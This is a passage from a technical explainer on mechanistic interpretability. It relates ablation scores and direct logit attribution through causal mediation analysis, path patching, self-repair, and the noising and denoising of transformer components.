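The remedy is to compare the ablation score with the *change* in the component's direct effect under the same replacement. Suppose a head directly adds 3.4 to a logit on one text and 3 on average. Mean ablation reduces this direct effect by 0.4, so the measures agree if the logit also falls by 0.4. If the logit falls by only 0.1, changes in later components or in the normalization scale must account for the other 0.3.

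Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, apply the same accounting to sets of heads, with one equation for zeroing their outputs and another for replacing them with averages. Their direct scores omit the final normalisation, so its effects also fall into the remainder. They stress that the equations hold by definition. Using direct scores to predict the result of an ablation further assumes that the remainder is small, which has to be checked.

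The reference value is probably not the main reason the two measures diverged in the model where McGrath and colleagues found the mismatch. They used resample ablation, and in the cases they illustrate, the replacements had an average direct effect of about zero. That makes sense for factual prompts with many different answers, since a layer's output on a prompt about one person's sport should have little direct effect on the name of another person's city. But a constant push towards one token would remain after averaging, so the head that Janiak and colleagues found pushing towards "bottom" regardless of its input would score close to zero under resample ablation.

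Both 3 and 0 are valid answers for the head in the first example. The head adds 3 to the token's logit, but it doesn't help distinguish one text from another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, make this point about the IOI task. In their view, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation suits one who wants to study only how the model selects the right name.

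Miller and colleagues also show that the type of ablation can change which components count as important in a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One attention head uses only the characters' positions from the input. Zeroing the link from the input to that head destroys the position information, so the link counts as part of the circuit. It does not count under resampling, which leaves the information intact because the positions are the same for every text. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to fail on this model because they used or approximated resampling while the answer key assumed zeroing. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score links and used a key based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

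### Choosing which output to compare

Direct logit attribution is measured in logits, so it is comparable only with an ablation score for the same logit or logit difference. Components rank differently on the logit than on the logit difference. In the earlier example, zeroing the outputs of A, B and C one at a time, at a fixed scale, would put B second by size of effect on the logit of "Mary" but last by size of effect on the logit difference.

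Measuring effects by probability instead of logit difference can also change where a computation appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" by swapping the subject, then restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at different positions. The effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when measured by logit difference.

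Measuring importance by probability can also miss harmful components. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiment, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 after the swap, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Restoring one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet their cut-off for detection, but the head's effect was clear in the logit difference. Ablating a harmful component raises the probability instead, so the measured effect is limited when the answer is already almost certain.

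When importance is measured by a change in loss, it also depends on what the predictions are compared with. Li and Janson describe a model that computes a good answer and then adds noise that makes its predictions neither better nor worse on average. Removing the noise would not change the average loss against the correct answers, but it would change the loss against the model's original predictions, so the components that add the noise count as important only under the second comparison.

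### How much the method changes the result

Early comparisons found that choices many papers had treated as details had large effects on measured importance. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in importance at the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher when they corrupted the input with noise than when they swapped words. Results also depended on which words they corrupted. When they corrupted the second "John" in IOI sentences, they missed most of the name movers, but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

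Miller and colleagues re-examined the result that the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when averages replace the other heads' outputs. Using resampled outputs instead of averages lowered the figure. Cutting individual links between components instead of replacing whole outputs raised it, in one version to a median well above 100%. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between sentences.

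Results in more recent models also depend on what replaces the ablated activations. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) identifies circuits for completing Python documentation by replacing everything outside them with activations from a corrupted prompt. With averages instead, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the range of inputs they were derived from. With resampling, they had a small but statistically significant advantage on those inputs in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model with averages, and with zeros it disappeared or, in two of the Pythia models, reversed.

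These tests replace most of a model at once, and *Circuit Condensation* suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of links a researcher cuts. Scores for single components may therefore be more stable. Li and Janson's rank correlations somewhat support this, since mean and resample ablation both produced rankings similar to those from matched counterfactuals. Zero ablation's rankings were considerably less similar.

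Single-component scores also vary from text to text. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact rather than approximate effect of every link in GPT-2 small on individual IOI sentences, and found that the effects varied greatly between sentences. They argue that an importance score is therefore a random variable that depends on both the text and the replacement, and that researchers should estimate its average and report the uncertainty. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between replacements. A gap between the two measures on a single text with a single replacement is therefore weak evidence of compensation.

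## Direct effect, total effect and the compensation between them

The formula relating the two scores contains a remainder, $R_i$, which combines the responses of later components with the change in the normalisation scale. Separating these contributions requires specifying which parts of the model are allowed to respond when a component changes. McGrath and colleagues do this with definitions from causal inference, under which the two scores measure different effects of the same intervention.

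### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of exogenous variables, endogenous variables, and functions that determine the endogenous ones. The exogenous variables describe outside conditions that nothing in the model determines, and a probability distribution gives the chance of each setting. Each endogenous variable has a function that calculates its value from other variables, so the values of the exogenous variables determine all the others.

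A language model fits this description. The prompt is the exogenous variable, as in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), and its distribution is given by the set of prompts the researcher studies. The endogenous variables are the components' outputs, the final normalisation scale and the logits. The functions that determine them are the model's computations, with the weights fixed.

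*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) draws a causal graph with an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else fixed, can change the second. For a network, this graph is the same as the computation graph. A head's output can have arrows to components in later layers, at its own position and (through attention) at later ones. It has none to the other heads in its layer, which run in parallel with it, or to earlier positions. If the head acts at the last position, its output also has an arrow directly to the logits.

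An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$, replaces the function for $Z$ with the constant $z'$. This removes every arrow into $Z$ but keeps the arrows out of it, so later variables still depend on $Z$ as usual. Ablation does this by overwriting a component's output and letting the rest of the model run. The earlier notation $c_i \leftarrow a$ therefore means the same as $\mathrm{do}(c_i = a)$.

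In most sciences, researchers have to infer a causal model's functions from data, and they can rarely observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Pearl explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) that this makes some effects impossible to estimate from ordinary experiments. Interpretability researchers don't have this problem because they know every weight, can read every variable, and can run the model on the same prompt as often as they like. But most of the variables have no obvious meaning, as McGrath and colleagues point out. Describing a network as a causal model also doesn't imply that the network itself reasons about causes.

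### Total, direct and indirect effects

In one of Pearl's examples, a birth-control pill may directly raise the risk of blood clots. But pregnancy also raises that risk, and the pill lowers it by preventing pregnancies. The total effect combines both routes, so it could be close to zero even if the direct effect is harmful.

For a language model, let the cause be one component's output, $c_i$, which a researcher changes from its clean value $c_i(x)$ to a replacement $a$. Let $M$ stand for all the other variables between the component and the output $y$, with clean values $m(x)$. McGrath and colleagues' definitions are then

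$$\mathrm{TE} = y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c_i = a)) - y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c_i = c_i(x)))$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c_i = a,\; M = m(x))) - y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c_i = c_i(x)))$$

$$\mathrm{IE} = y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c_i = c_i(x),\; M = \tilde m)) - y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c_i = c_i(x)))$$

The total effect (TE) of ablating a component is the change in the output when everything downstream can respond. The direct effect (DE) is the change when every other variable is held at its clean value, so the ablation can affect the output only through the direct path. The indirect effect (IE) is the change when the component keeps its clean value but the other variables take the values $\tilde m$ they would have after the ablation.

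McGrath and colleagues' formula for $\tilde m$ does not quite match this description, because it takes the values from a run on the prompt that supplied the replacement. That run differs from the clean one in every component, so the values would include changes unrelated to $c_i$. In Pearl's definition, the mediating variables take the values they reach when only the cause changes. For a component, this means running the original prompt with $c_i$ ablated and recording the downstream activations. The rest of this section uses Pearl's definition.

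Pearl also distinguishes between two kinds of direct effect. A controlled direct effect holds the mediating variables at a level the researcher chooses, and a natural direct effect holds them at the level they would have had without the change. If a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin, the natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without it. The controlled direct effect is nonzero when the aspirin is held at an effective dose. McGrath and colleagues measure a natural direct effect, since they hold later components at their clean values.

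Whether an effect counts as direct depends on the units in the graph. If the unit is a single head, and the MLP runs after the heads, the head's influence on the MLP in the same layer is part of its indirect effect. If the unit is the whole layer, the MLP's response is part of the unit and can count towards its direct effect. The distinction also depends on what is treated as the cause. Geiger and colleagues follow another common convention, in which the input is the cause and the component is a mediator.

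### Why the scores measure these effects

Each effect above is the value after the change minus the value before it, so removing a helpful component has a negative effect. Importance scores are these effects with the sign reversed, so a helpful component has positive scores.

That the ablation score measures the total effect follows almost immediately from the definition. Setting $c_i$ to $c_i(x)$ gives it the value it already had, so this intervention leaves the run unchanged and the last term of the total effect is simply $y(x)$. Therefore

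$$\mathrm{TE} = y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c_i = a)) - y(x) = -A_i(x, a)$$

The proof for the direct effect uses the structure of the residual stream. Let $u$ again be the unembedding direction and $\sigma^*$ the scale on the clean run. Suppose the component acts at the last position, where the final stream is $r$. Changing $c_i$ to $a$ and holding every other component at its clean value gives the stream $r + a - c_i$. The normalisation scale is one of the variables in $M$, so it also keeps its clean value. In a model with RMSNorm, the direct effect is then

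$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{(r + a - c_i)\cdot u}{\sigma^*} - \frac{r \cdot u}{\sigma^*} = \frac{a \cdot u}{\sigma^*} - \frac{c_i \cdot u}{\sigma^*}$$

The direct effect is the direct logit attribution of the replacement minus that of the original output. LayerNorm's constant term cancels in the subtraction. Under zero ablation, the replacement's attribution is zero, so the direct effect is minus the component's direct logit attribution. McGrath and colleagues write that the direct effect and the unembedding score are equal in this case, but their equation makes the direct effect the negative of the score.

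The proof depends on freezing the scale. In the earlier example with components A, B and C, A had a direct logit attribution of 3.6 to the difference between "Mary" and "John". Removing A with the scale frozen changes the difference by exactly −3.6. If the scale adjusts to the new stream, the change is −5.2, even though B and C write the same vectors as before. Researchers don't always freeze the scale. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures direct effects by swapping a component's output in the stream just before the final normalisation, which then acts on the altered stream.

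In the last layer, the two effects should nearly coincide, because no components follow the MLP and only the final scale can make them differ. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tests this on pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's request and call for different tools. The researchers replaced the last MLP's output on one prompt with its output on the other and measured the change in the logit difference between the tools. They calculated the direct effect by projecting the change in the MLP's output onto the difference between the tools' unembedding directions. Over 16 pairs, the median direct effect was 0.98 times the measured change in a Gemma model and 1.00 times in a Qwen model, and the signs agreed on every pair.

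### The accounting identity

For a component earlier in the network, the total effect also includes how later components respond. Their response can affect the logits only by changing other components' direct contributions, the final scale, or both.

Let $d_j = c_j \cdot u / \sigma^*$ be component *j*'s direct logit attribution on the clean run, and let $d_j'$ be the same quantity on the ablated run, still divided by the clean scale. Components upstream of the ablation, or beside it in the same layer, write the same outputs in both runs and cancel in the subtraction. What remains is

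$$\mathrm{TE} = \underbrace{(d_i' - d_i)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \text{ downstream}} (d_j' - d_j)}_{\text{responses of later components}} + N_i$$

Here $d_i'$ is the attribution of the replacement $a$, and $N_i$ is the contribution of the change in the final scale. For a component at an earlier position, the direct effect is zero because its output does not enter the final sum.

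Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect, which equals the sum of the last two terms, or $-R_i$ in the earlier notation. McGrath and colleagues define their compensatory effect as the sum over later attention and MLP layers only, without $N_i$, so the two quantities can differ for the same ablation. Rushing and Nanda also use "direct effect" for $d_i$ itself and write $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ for its change under ablation, which is the direct effect as defined above.

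The head from the start of the puzzle had a direct score of 0.5, but removing it lowered the logit by only 0.2. If the replacement adds nothing to the logit, the direct effect is −0.5, the total effect is −0.2, and the compensation is 0.3. Many combinations of changes could produce this net figure, and the table gives an invented example.

| Part of the model | Direct contribution before | After | Change |
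|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Later head P | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Later head Q | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Later MLP layer | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Change in final scale | | | +0.05 |
| Total effect | | | −0.20 |

After the ablation, P contributes more and the MLP layer opposes the answer less. Q contributes slightly less, apparently because it relied on the missing head. The total effect alone would not reveal these three changes, and a compensation of zero would not show that the later components were unaffected by the ablation, because their changes could cancel out.

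If the logit had fallen by 0.8 instead, the compensation would have been −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this case downstream breakage, where later components perform worse because of the ablation. If the logit had risen, the compensation would have exceeded 0.5 and the prediction would have improved without the head. Removing a head that lowers the correct answer's logit has a positive direct effect, so compensation has to be negative to offset it.

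McGrath and colleagues started from the expectation that ablating a helpful component should lower the logit by at least the component's direct score. The identity also shows when this holds. If the replacement adds nothing to the logit, the expectation holds only if the later components and the scale, taken together, do not raise the logit again, which the architecture does not guarantee.

The total effect of a change is not, in general, the sum of its direct and indirect effects. Pearl proves that it equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. In linear models, reversing a change flips the sign of its effects, so the ordinary sum holds. A language model is far from linear, but the sum still holds exactly if the final scale stays fixed, because the last step adds the later components' contributions to the ablated component's own, however the later components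 respond to the ablation. For the same reason, the direct effect would be the same if one held later components at their ablated values instead of their clean ones.

When the scale can change, the contributions no longer combine independently, because each one alters the divisor for all the others. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning* defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to the total effect by definition, but the indirect effect includes any such interaction.

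### Path patching

Direct logit attribution uses a formula to calculate a component's direct effect on the logits. Researchers can also measure this effect experimentally with path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of the IOI task. Path patching carries out the resets in the definition, and it can also measure one component's direct effect on another.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the need for path patching with three components, A, B and C. If replacing A's output changes C, A may affect C directly, or it may affect only B, which then affects C. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases because it changes everything downstream of A, whereas path patching lets the change reach only the chosen target.

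*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure as four runs of the model. The sender is the component whose influence is being measured, and the receiver is the component that may read its output.

1. Run the model on the prompt that will supply the replacement and record the outputs.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record the outputs.
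3. Run it on the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced. Hold every other downstream component at its value from run 2, but let the receiver recompute, and record its new value.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more. Set the receiver to that new value and let everything after it respond.

If the receiver is the logits, run 3 already measures the direct effect, because every component except the sender has its clean value. Whether the result exactly matches direct logit attribution then depends only on the replacement and on whether the researcher also froze the normalisation scale.

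*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared unembedding scores with direct effects for the neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small. It unembedded the neurons' outputs to see which years they favoured, then path-patched the same neurons to the logits, with replacements from prompts in which the first year ended in "01". The two sets of results differed only in magnitude. Patching the ten most important neurons together also gave the same result as adding up their separate direct effects, which the additive formula predicts as long as the scale barely changes.

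Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. Their basic example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, the network computes

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. A single path can be changed by treating the four appearances as separate inputs and giving only one a different value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this corresponds to Pearl's path-specific effect, which switches off selected paths instead of holding variables constant.

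The layer $f_0$ reaches the output along two of these paths, directly and through $f_1$. Suppose, for example, that $x = 1$, $f_0(x) = 2$ and $f_1(s) = 4 - s$. The normal output is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. We can now replace the 2 from $f_0$ with 0 on one or both paths.

| Where the replacement applies | $f_1$ | $f_0$ in the final sum | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 (direct) |
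| Path through $f_1$ only | 3 | 2 | 6 | +2 (indirect) |
| Both paths | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 (total) |

Ablating $f_0$ in the usual way would change nothing, although it directly contributes half the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an account of how induction heads work in a small attention-only model. These heads predict that a sequence will repeat, so after "A B … A" they favour "B". In the simplest account, each head forms its query directly from the current token's embedding. Keeping only that path to the query explained 48.7% of the heads' effect on the loss, where 0% means doing no better than treating the heads as irrelevant. Adding the paths that carry the same token through the eight heads of the previous layer raised the figure to 72.6%. The embedding therefore also had a large indirect effect, which ablating it would have mixed with the direct one.

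### How the two effects come apart

McGrath and colleagues illustrate compensation with a model that has an exogenous variable $u$, a component $x$ that normally equals $u$, and an output

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

(Here $u$ and $x$ are single numbers, not the unembedding direction and the text.) They ask which functions $f$ keep the output the same when a researcher sets $x$ to zero, and give two answers:

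$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

With erasure, the later component always cancels $x$, so the output is zero before and after the ablation. With self-repair, the later component contributes nothing while $x$ has its normal value and supplies the missing amount when $x$ changes, so the output is $u$ before and after. The table gives the effects of setting $x$ to zero when $u = 1$ in these two models and in a third, where $x$ acts only through the later component ($y = f$ and $f = x$).

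| Model | Clean $f$ | Clean output | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Indirect action only | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Erasure and self-repair have the same direct, indirect and total effects. They differ in the clean run, where the later component contributes −1 under erasure and nothing under self-repair. To distinguish them, a researcher has to measure the later component's contribution before the ablation as well as how much it changes.

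A small ablation score means different things under erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, $x$ makes no net contribution to the output, so a score of zero seems a fair summary of its influence. Under self-repair, the score is still zero even though the clean output comes entirely from $x$. Ahmad and colleagues write that compensation can make ablation underestimate a component's importance in this way.

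Erasure in real models is rarely complete. The heads that Janiak and colleagues studied erased most of an earlier head's output but not all of it. Rushing and Nanda also require that the erasing component respond to the output it erases. Two components may push in opposite directions because both respond to a third component further upstream. If neither depends on the other's output, ablating one leaves the other's contribution unchanged, so there is no erasure or compensation, even though their direct scores have opposite signs on every prompt.

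The third model in the table shows the opposite disagreement. A score based on the direct effect would be zero, although the output depends entirely on $x$. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in early layers, which had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI task nearly fit the pattern too, since nearly all of their effect passes through the name mover heads.

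### Why the correlation falls

Researchers often summarise the disagreement by the correlation between the two scores across components or prompts. McGrath and colleagues attribute the low correlations they found in most layers to later components that counteract the ablation. But compensation that always offsets the same share of the direct effect can't produce a low correlation by itself. If the total effect is always 30% of the direct effect, the scores lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.3 and have a correlation of 1.

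For the correlation to fall, the ablation score must also vary for reasons unrelated to the direct score. Let $D_i$ be a component's direct score, $k$ the share that later components offset, and $\varepsilon_i$ everything else that affects the ablation score:

$$A_i = (1 - k)\,D_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If $\varepsilon_i$ is independent of $D_i$ and the two have standard deviations $s_\varepsilon$ and $s_D$, then

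$$\mathrm{corr}(D, A) = \frac{(1-k)\,s_D}{\sqrt{(1-k)^2 s_D^2 + s_\varepsilon^2}}$$

Compensation shrinks the part of the ablation score that follows the direct score but leaves the other variation unchanged, so the other variation comes to account for most of the differences in ablation score. The table illustrates this with made-up values, $s_D = 1$ and $s_\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Share offset | Slope | Correlation with no other variation | Correlation with other variation |
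|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

In a real model, $\varepsilon_i$ would include indirect effects unrelated to the direct score, the replacement's own contribution towards the answer, and changes in the final scale. Random replacements also add variation unless the researcher averages over many of them.

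The share of the direct effect that is offset can also vary across components or prompts. Suppose this share has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is independent of the direct score, the direct scores average zero, and nothing else varies. The correlation between direct and total effects would be 0.98 if the average share were zero, but 0.83 if it were 70%, because the same variation in the share is larger relative to the 30% that remains.

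A low correlation alone is therefore not evidence of compensation, since a set of components with large indirect effects and little direct effect would produce one even without compensation. The slope is more informative because it equals $1 - k$ under these assumptions, but it is misleading if indirect effects are correlated with direct ones. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear correlation between the two measures across individual tokens, and they suggest that later components may offset its direct effect almost completely. Partial compensation that varies greatly between tokens could produce a similar scatter.

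## Treating the component as a mediator of the input

The definitions in the previous section treat a component's output as the cause. An older approach treats a change in the input as the cause and the component as a mediator, a variable that transmits part of the input's effect on the model's output. Interpretability researchers use both approaches, so the same term can refer to different quantities in different papers.

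The older approach comes from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, giving up smoking may prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) uses this case to explain their "pure direct effect", which is the effect that giving up would have if the patient's blood pressure stayed as it would have been with continued smoking. Pearl adopted this concept in 2001 and renamed it the natural direct effect. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends time under both conditions, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. One such assumption is that the exposure and the intermediate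 variable never interact to cause the disease. With a language model, a researcher can separate the effects directly by running the model on one prompt and giving a single component the output it had on another.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias. For one prompt, "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" (3.1%) by the probability of "she" (22.4%), which gave about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They define effects as proportional changes, so the total effect of this edit was about 93.

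They then split the effect into an indirect and a direct part for each neuron. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has when the prompt says "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the prompt to "man" but kept the neuron's activation from the "nurse" prompt. They used 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions.

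For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". They patched only the attention weights, so a head could change which positions it took information from, but the information at those positions still came from the original sentence.

The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all the heads, and patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all the neurons. The sum of the heads' separate indirect effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3% across the GPT-2 models. The neurons' separate effects in GPT-2 small summed to only 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3.

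Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons work synergistically. Some of the gap between the neurons' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects may come from measuring effects as ratios, because independent effects on a ratio multiply. If each neuron independently raised the ratio by a small percentage, and these increases summed to 4.0, their joint effect would be about 54. Compounding explains much less of the gap in GPT-2 XL, where the separate effects summed to 2.9 and the joint effect was 225.2.

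For heads, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in such a non-linear model. They show that this follows from a form of the no-interaction assumption, in which patching a head has the same effect whether the rest of the model runs on the sentence with "she" or the one with "he". When they plotted these two effects against each other for every head and example, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an $R^2$ of 0.78, so the assumption held well on average but individual cases varied.

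When the input is treated as the cause, anything else that varies with it can distort the estimated effect. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) studied which MLP layers mediate toxic output and argued that a conversation's topic can influence both the prompt and the toxicity of the reply. They estimated indirect effects from recorded activations, with and without an adjustment for topic. The adjustment spread responsibility for toxicity over more layers in both models they tested. The experiments were preliminary, with only three broad topics and few toxic replies.

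### One patch, two names

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John but replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence with other names. The replacement affects everything computed after the head. The resulting change in the logit difference is the head's total effect if the researcher treats the head as the cause. If the researcher instead treats the change of names as the cause, the same change is an indirect effect, the part of the input's effect that passes through the head.

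| What the researcher does | Name if the component is the cause | Name if the input is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the component its output from the other prompt and lets everything later respond | Total effect of the component | Indirect effect of the input through the component |
| Does the same but holds everything later at its clean value | Direct effect of the component | The part of the indirect effect that goes straight from the component to the logits |
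| Changes the prompt but holds the component at its clean output | No counterpart | Direct effect of the input |
| Changes the prompt and nothing else | No counterpart | Total effect of the input |

The "direct effect" of the input includes everything that passes through other components, so it has little to do with the direct effect that direct logit attribution measures.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, uses "indirect effect" for any change in the output that results from setting a component to another value, including zero or an average. Those two replacements don't come from a change in the input, so strictly speaking the component isn't mediating anything. Papers that follow this usage call an "indirect effect" what McGrath and colleagues would call a total effect.

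### Noising and denoising

With two prompts, a researcher can patch in either direction. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, noising means running the model on the clean prompt and inserting a component's output from the corrupted one, and denoising means running it on the corrupted prompt and inserting the clean output. Resample ablation and matched counterfactuals are forms of noising, while Zhang and Nanda's experiments on restoring components after a corruption use denoising.

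Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, but only denoising the neuron restores it. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" missing, whereas the neuron's clean activation already includes the result of the earlier steps.

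The two procedures use four runs in total. Let $y(p, q)$ be the model's output on prompt $p$ when the component's output is set to its value on prompt $q$, and let $x$ be the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one.

| | Component's output from $x$ | Component's output from $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on $x$ | $y(x, x)$, the clean run | $y(x, x')$, the noised run |
| Model runs on $x'$ | $y(x', x)$, the denoised run | $y(x', x')$, the corrupted run |

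Noising compares the two runs in the first row and denoising the two in the second. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the first difference the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the second the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\mathrm{NIE} = y(x, x) - y(x, x'), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = y(x', x) - y(x', x')$$

These names also conflict with Pearl's terminology, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Pearl's natural indirect effect holds the input at its baseline value, so when the corrupted prompt is the baseline, it is the quantity they call the PIE. In the rest of this section, NIE refers to the noising effect, which equals the ablation score when the replacement is taken from $x'$.

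### The interaction effect

The NIE and the PIE differ by what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the interaction effect (INT):

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = y(x, x) - y(x, x') - y(x', x) + y(x', x')$$

The INT measures how much the component's effect depends on which prompt the rest of the model processes. If it is positive, the component matters more when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. The total effect of changing the input is the sum of the PIE, the INT and a pure direct effect, $y(x, x') - y(x', x')$, which is the effect of changing everything except the component.

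Heimersheim and Nanda explain the gap between noising and denoising with two logical circuits. In an AND circuit, the output requires both the component and something else in the model to be intact. In an OR circuit, only one of them needs to be intact. The table applies the formulas to these two cases and to a simple sum.

| Circuit | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
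| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising misses the component in the OR circuit and denoising misses it in the AND circuit.

Interactions can arise for any component in a transformer because the residual stream carries information around it. The stream that a head reads also continues to later layers, along with the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the bypass. Patching changes what the head writes but leaves the bypass on its original input, so later components receive a mixture of activations from the two prompts. If they process this mixture non-linearly, one cannot cleanly divide the result between the head and the bypass.

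According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that natural effects are generally impossible to estimate if some variable affected by the cause influences the outcome both along the path of interest and along one that is supposed to be switched off. Causal inference researchers call such a variable a recanting witness because it would need to have its changed value on one path and its original value on the other. In a transformer, the stream just before the component is a recanting witness. Researchers can still measure the effects in a network by running all four combinations, but a single patch gives only one of the two indirect effects.

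### When the interaction is small

Let $\Psi(z)$ be the output as a function of the residual stream $z$ just after the component has written to it. Between the corrupted and the clean prompt, the component's own output changes by $\delta_c$ and the bypass by $\delta_b$. The four runs then correspond to four states of the stream, $z'$, $z' + \delta_c$, $z' + \delta_b$ and $z' + \delta_c + \delta_b$, which are the corners of a parallelogram. The INT is the change in $\Psi$ from adding $\delta_c$ when $\delta_b$ is present, minus the change from adding it when $\delta_b$ is absent. For a smooth function, this is a second derivative averaged over the parallelogram:

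$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_c^\top \bar H\, \delta_b, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_c \rVert\, \lVert \delta_b \rVert\, \max_z \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi(z) \rVert$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives, and the maximum is over the same parallelogram. For example, if $z$ is a single number and $\Psi(z) = z^2$, the INT is $2\delta_c \delta_b$. Halving either $\delta_c$ or $\delta_b$ halves the INT, and halving both divides it by four.

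The interaction is zero if either the component or the bypass is the same on both prompts, or if the effects of the two changes add, as they do when everything after the component is linear. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads' outputs from their clean to their corrupted values on the IOI task, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

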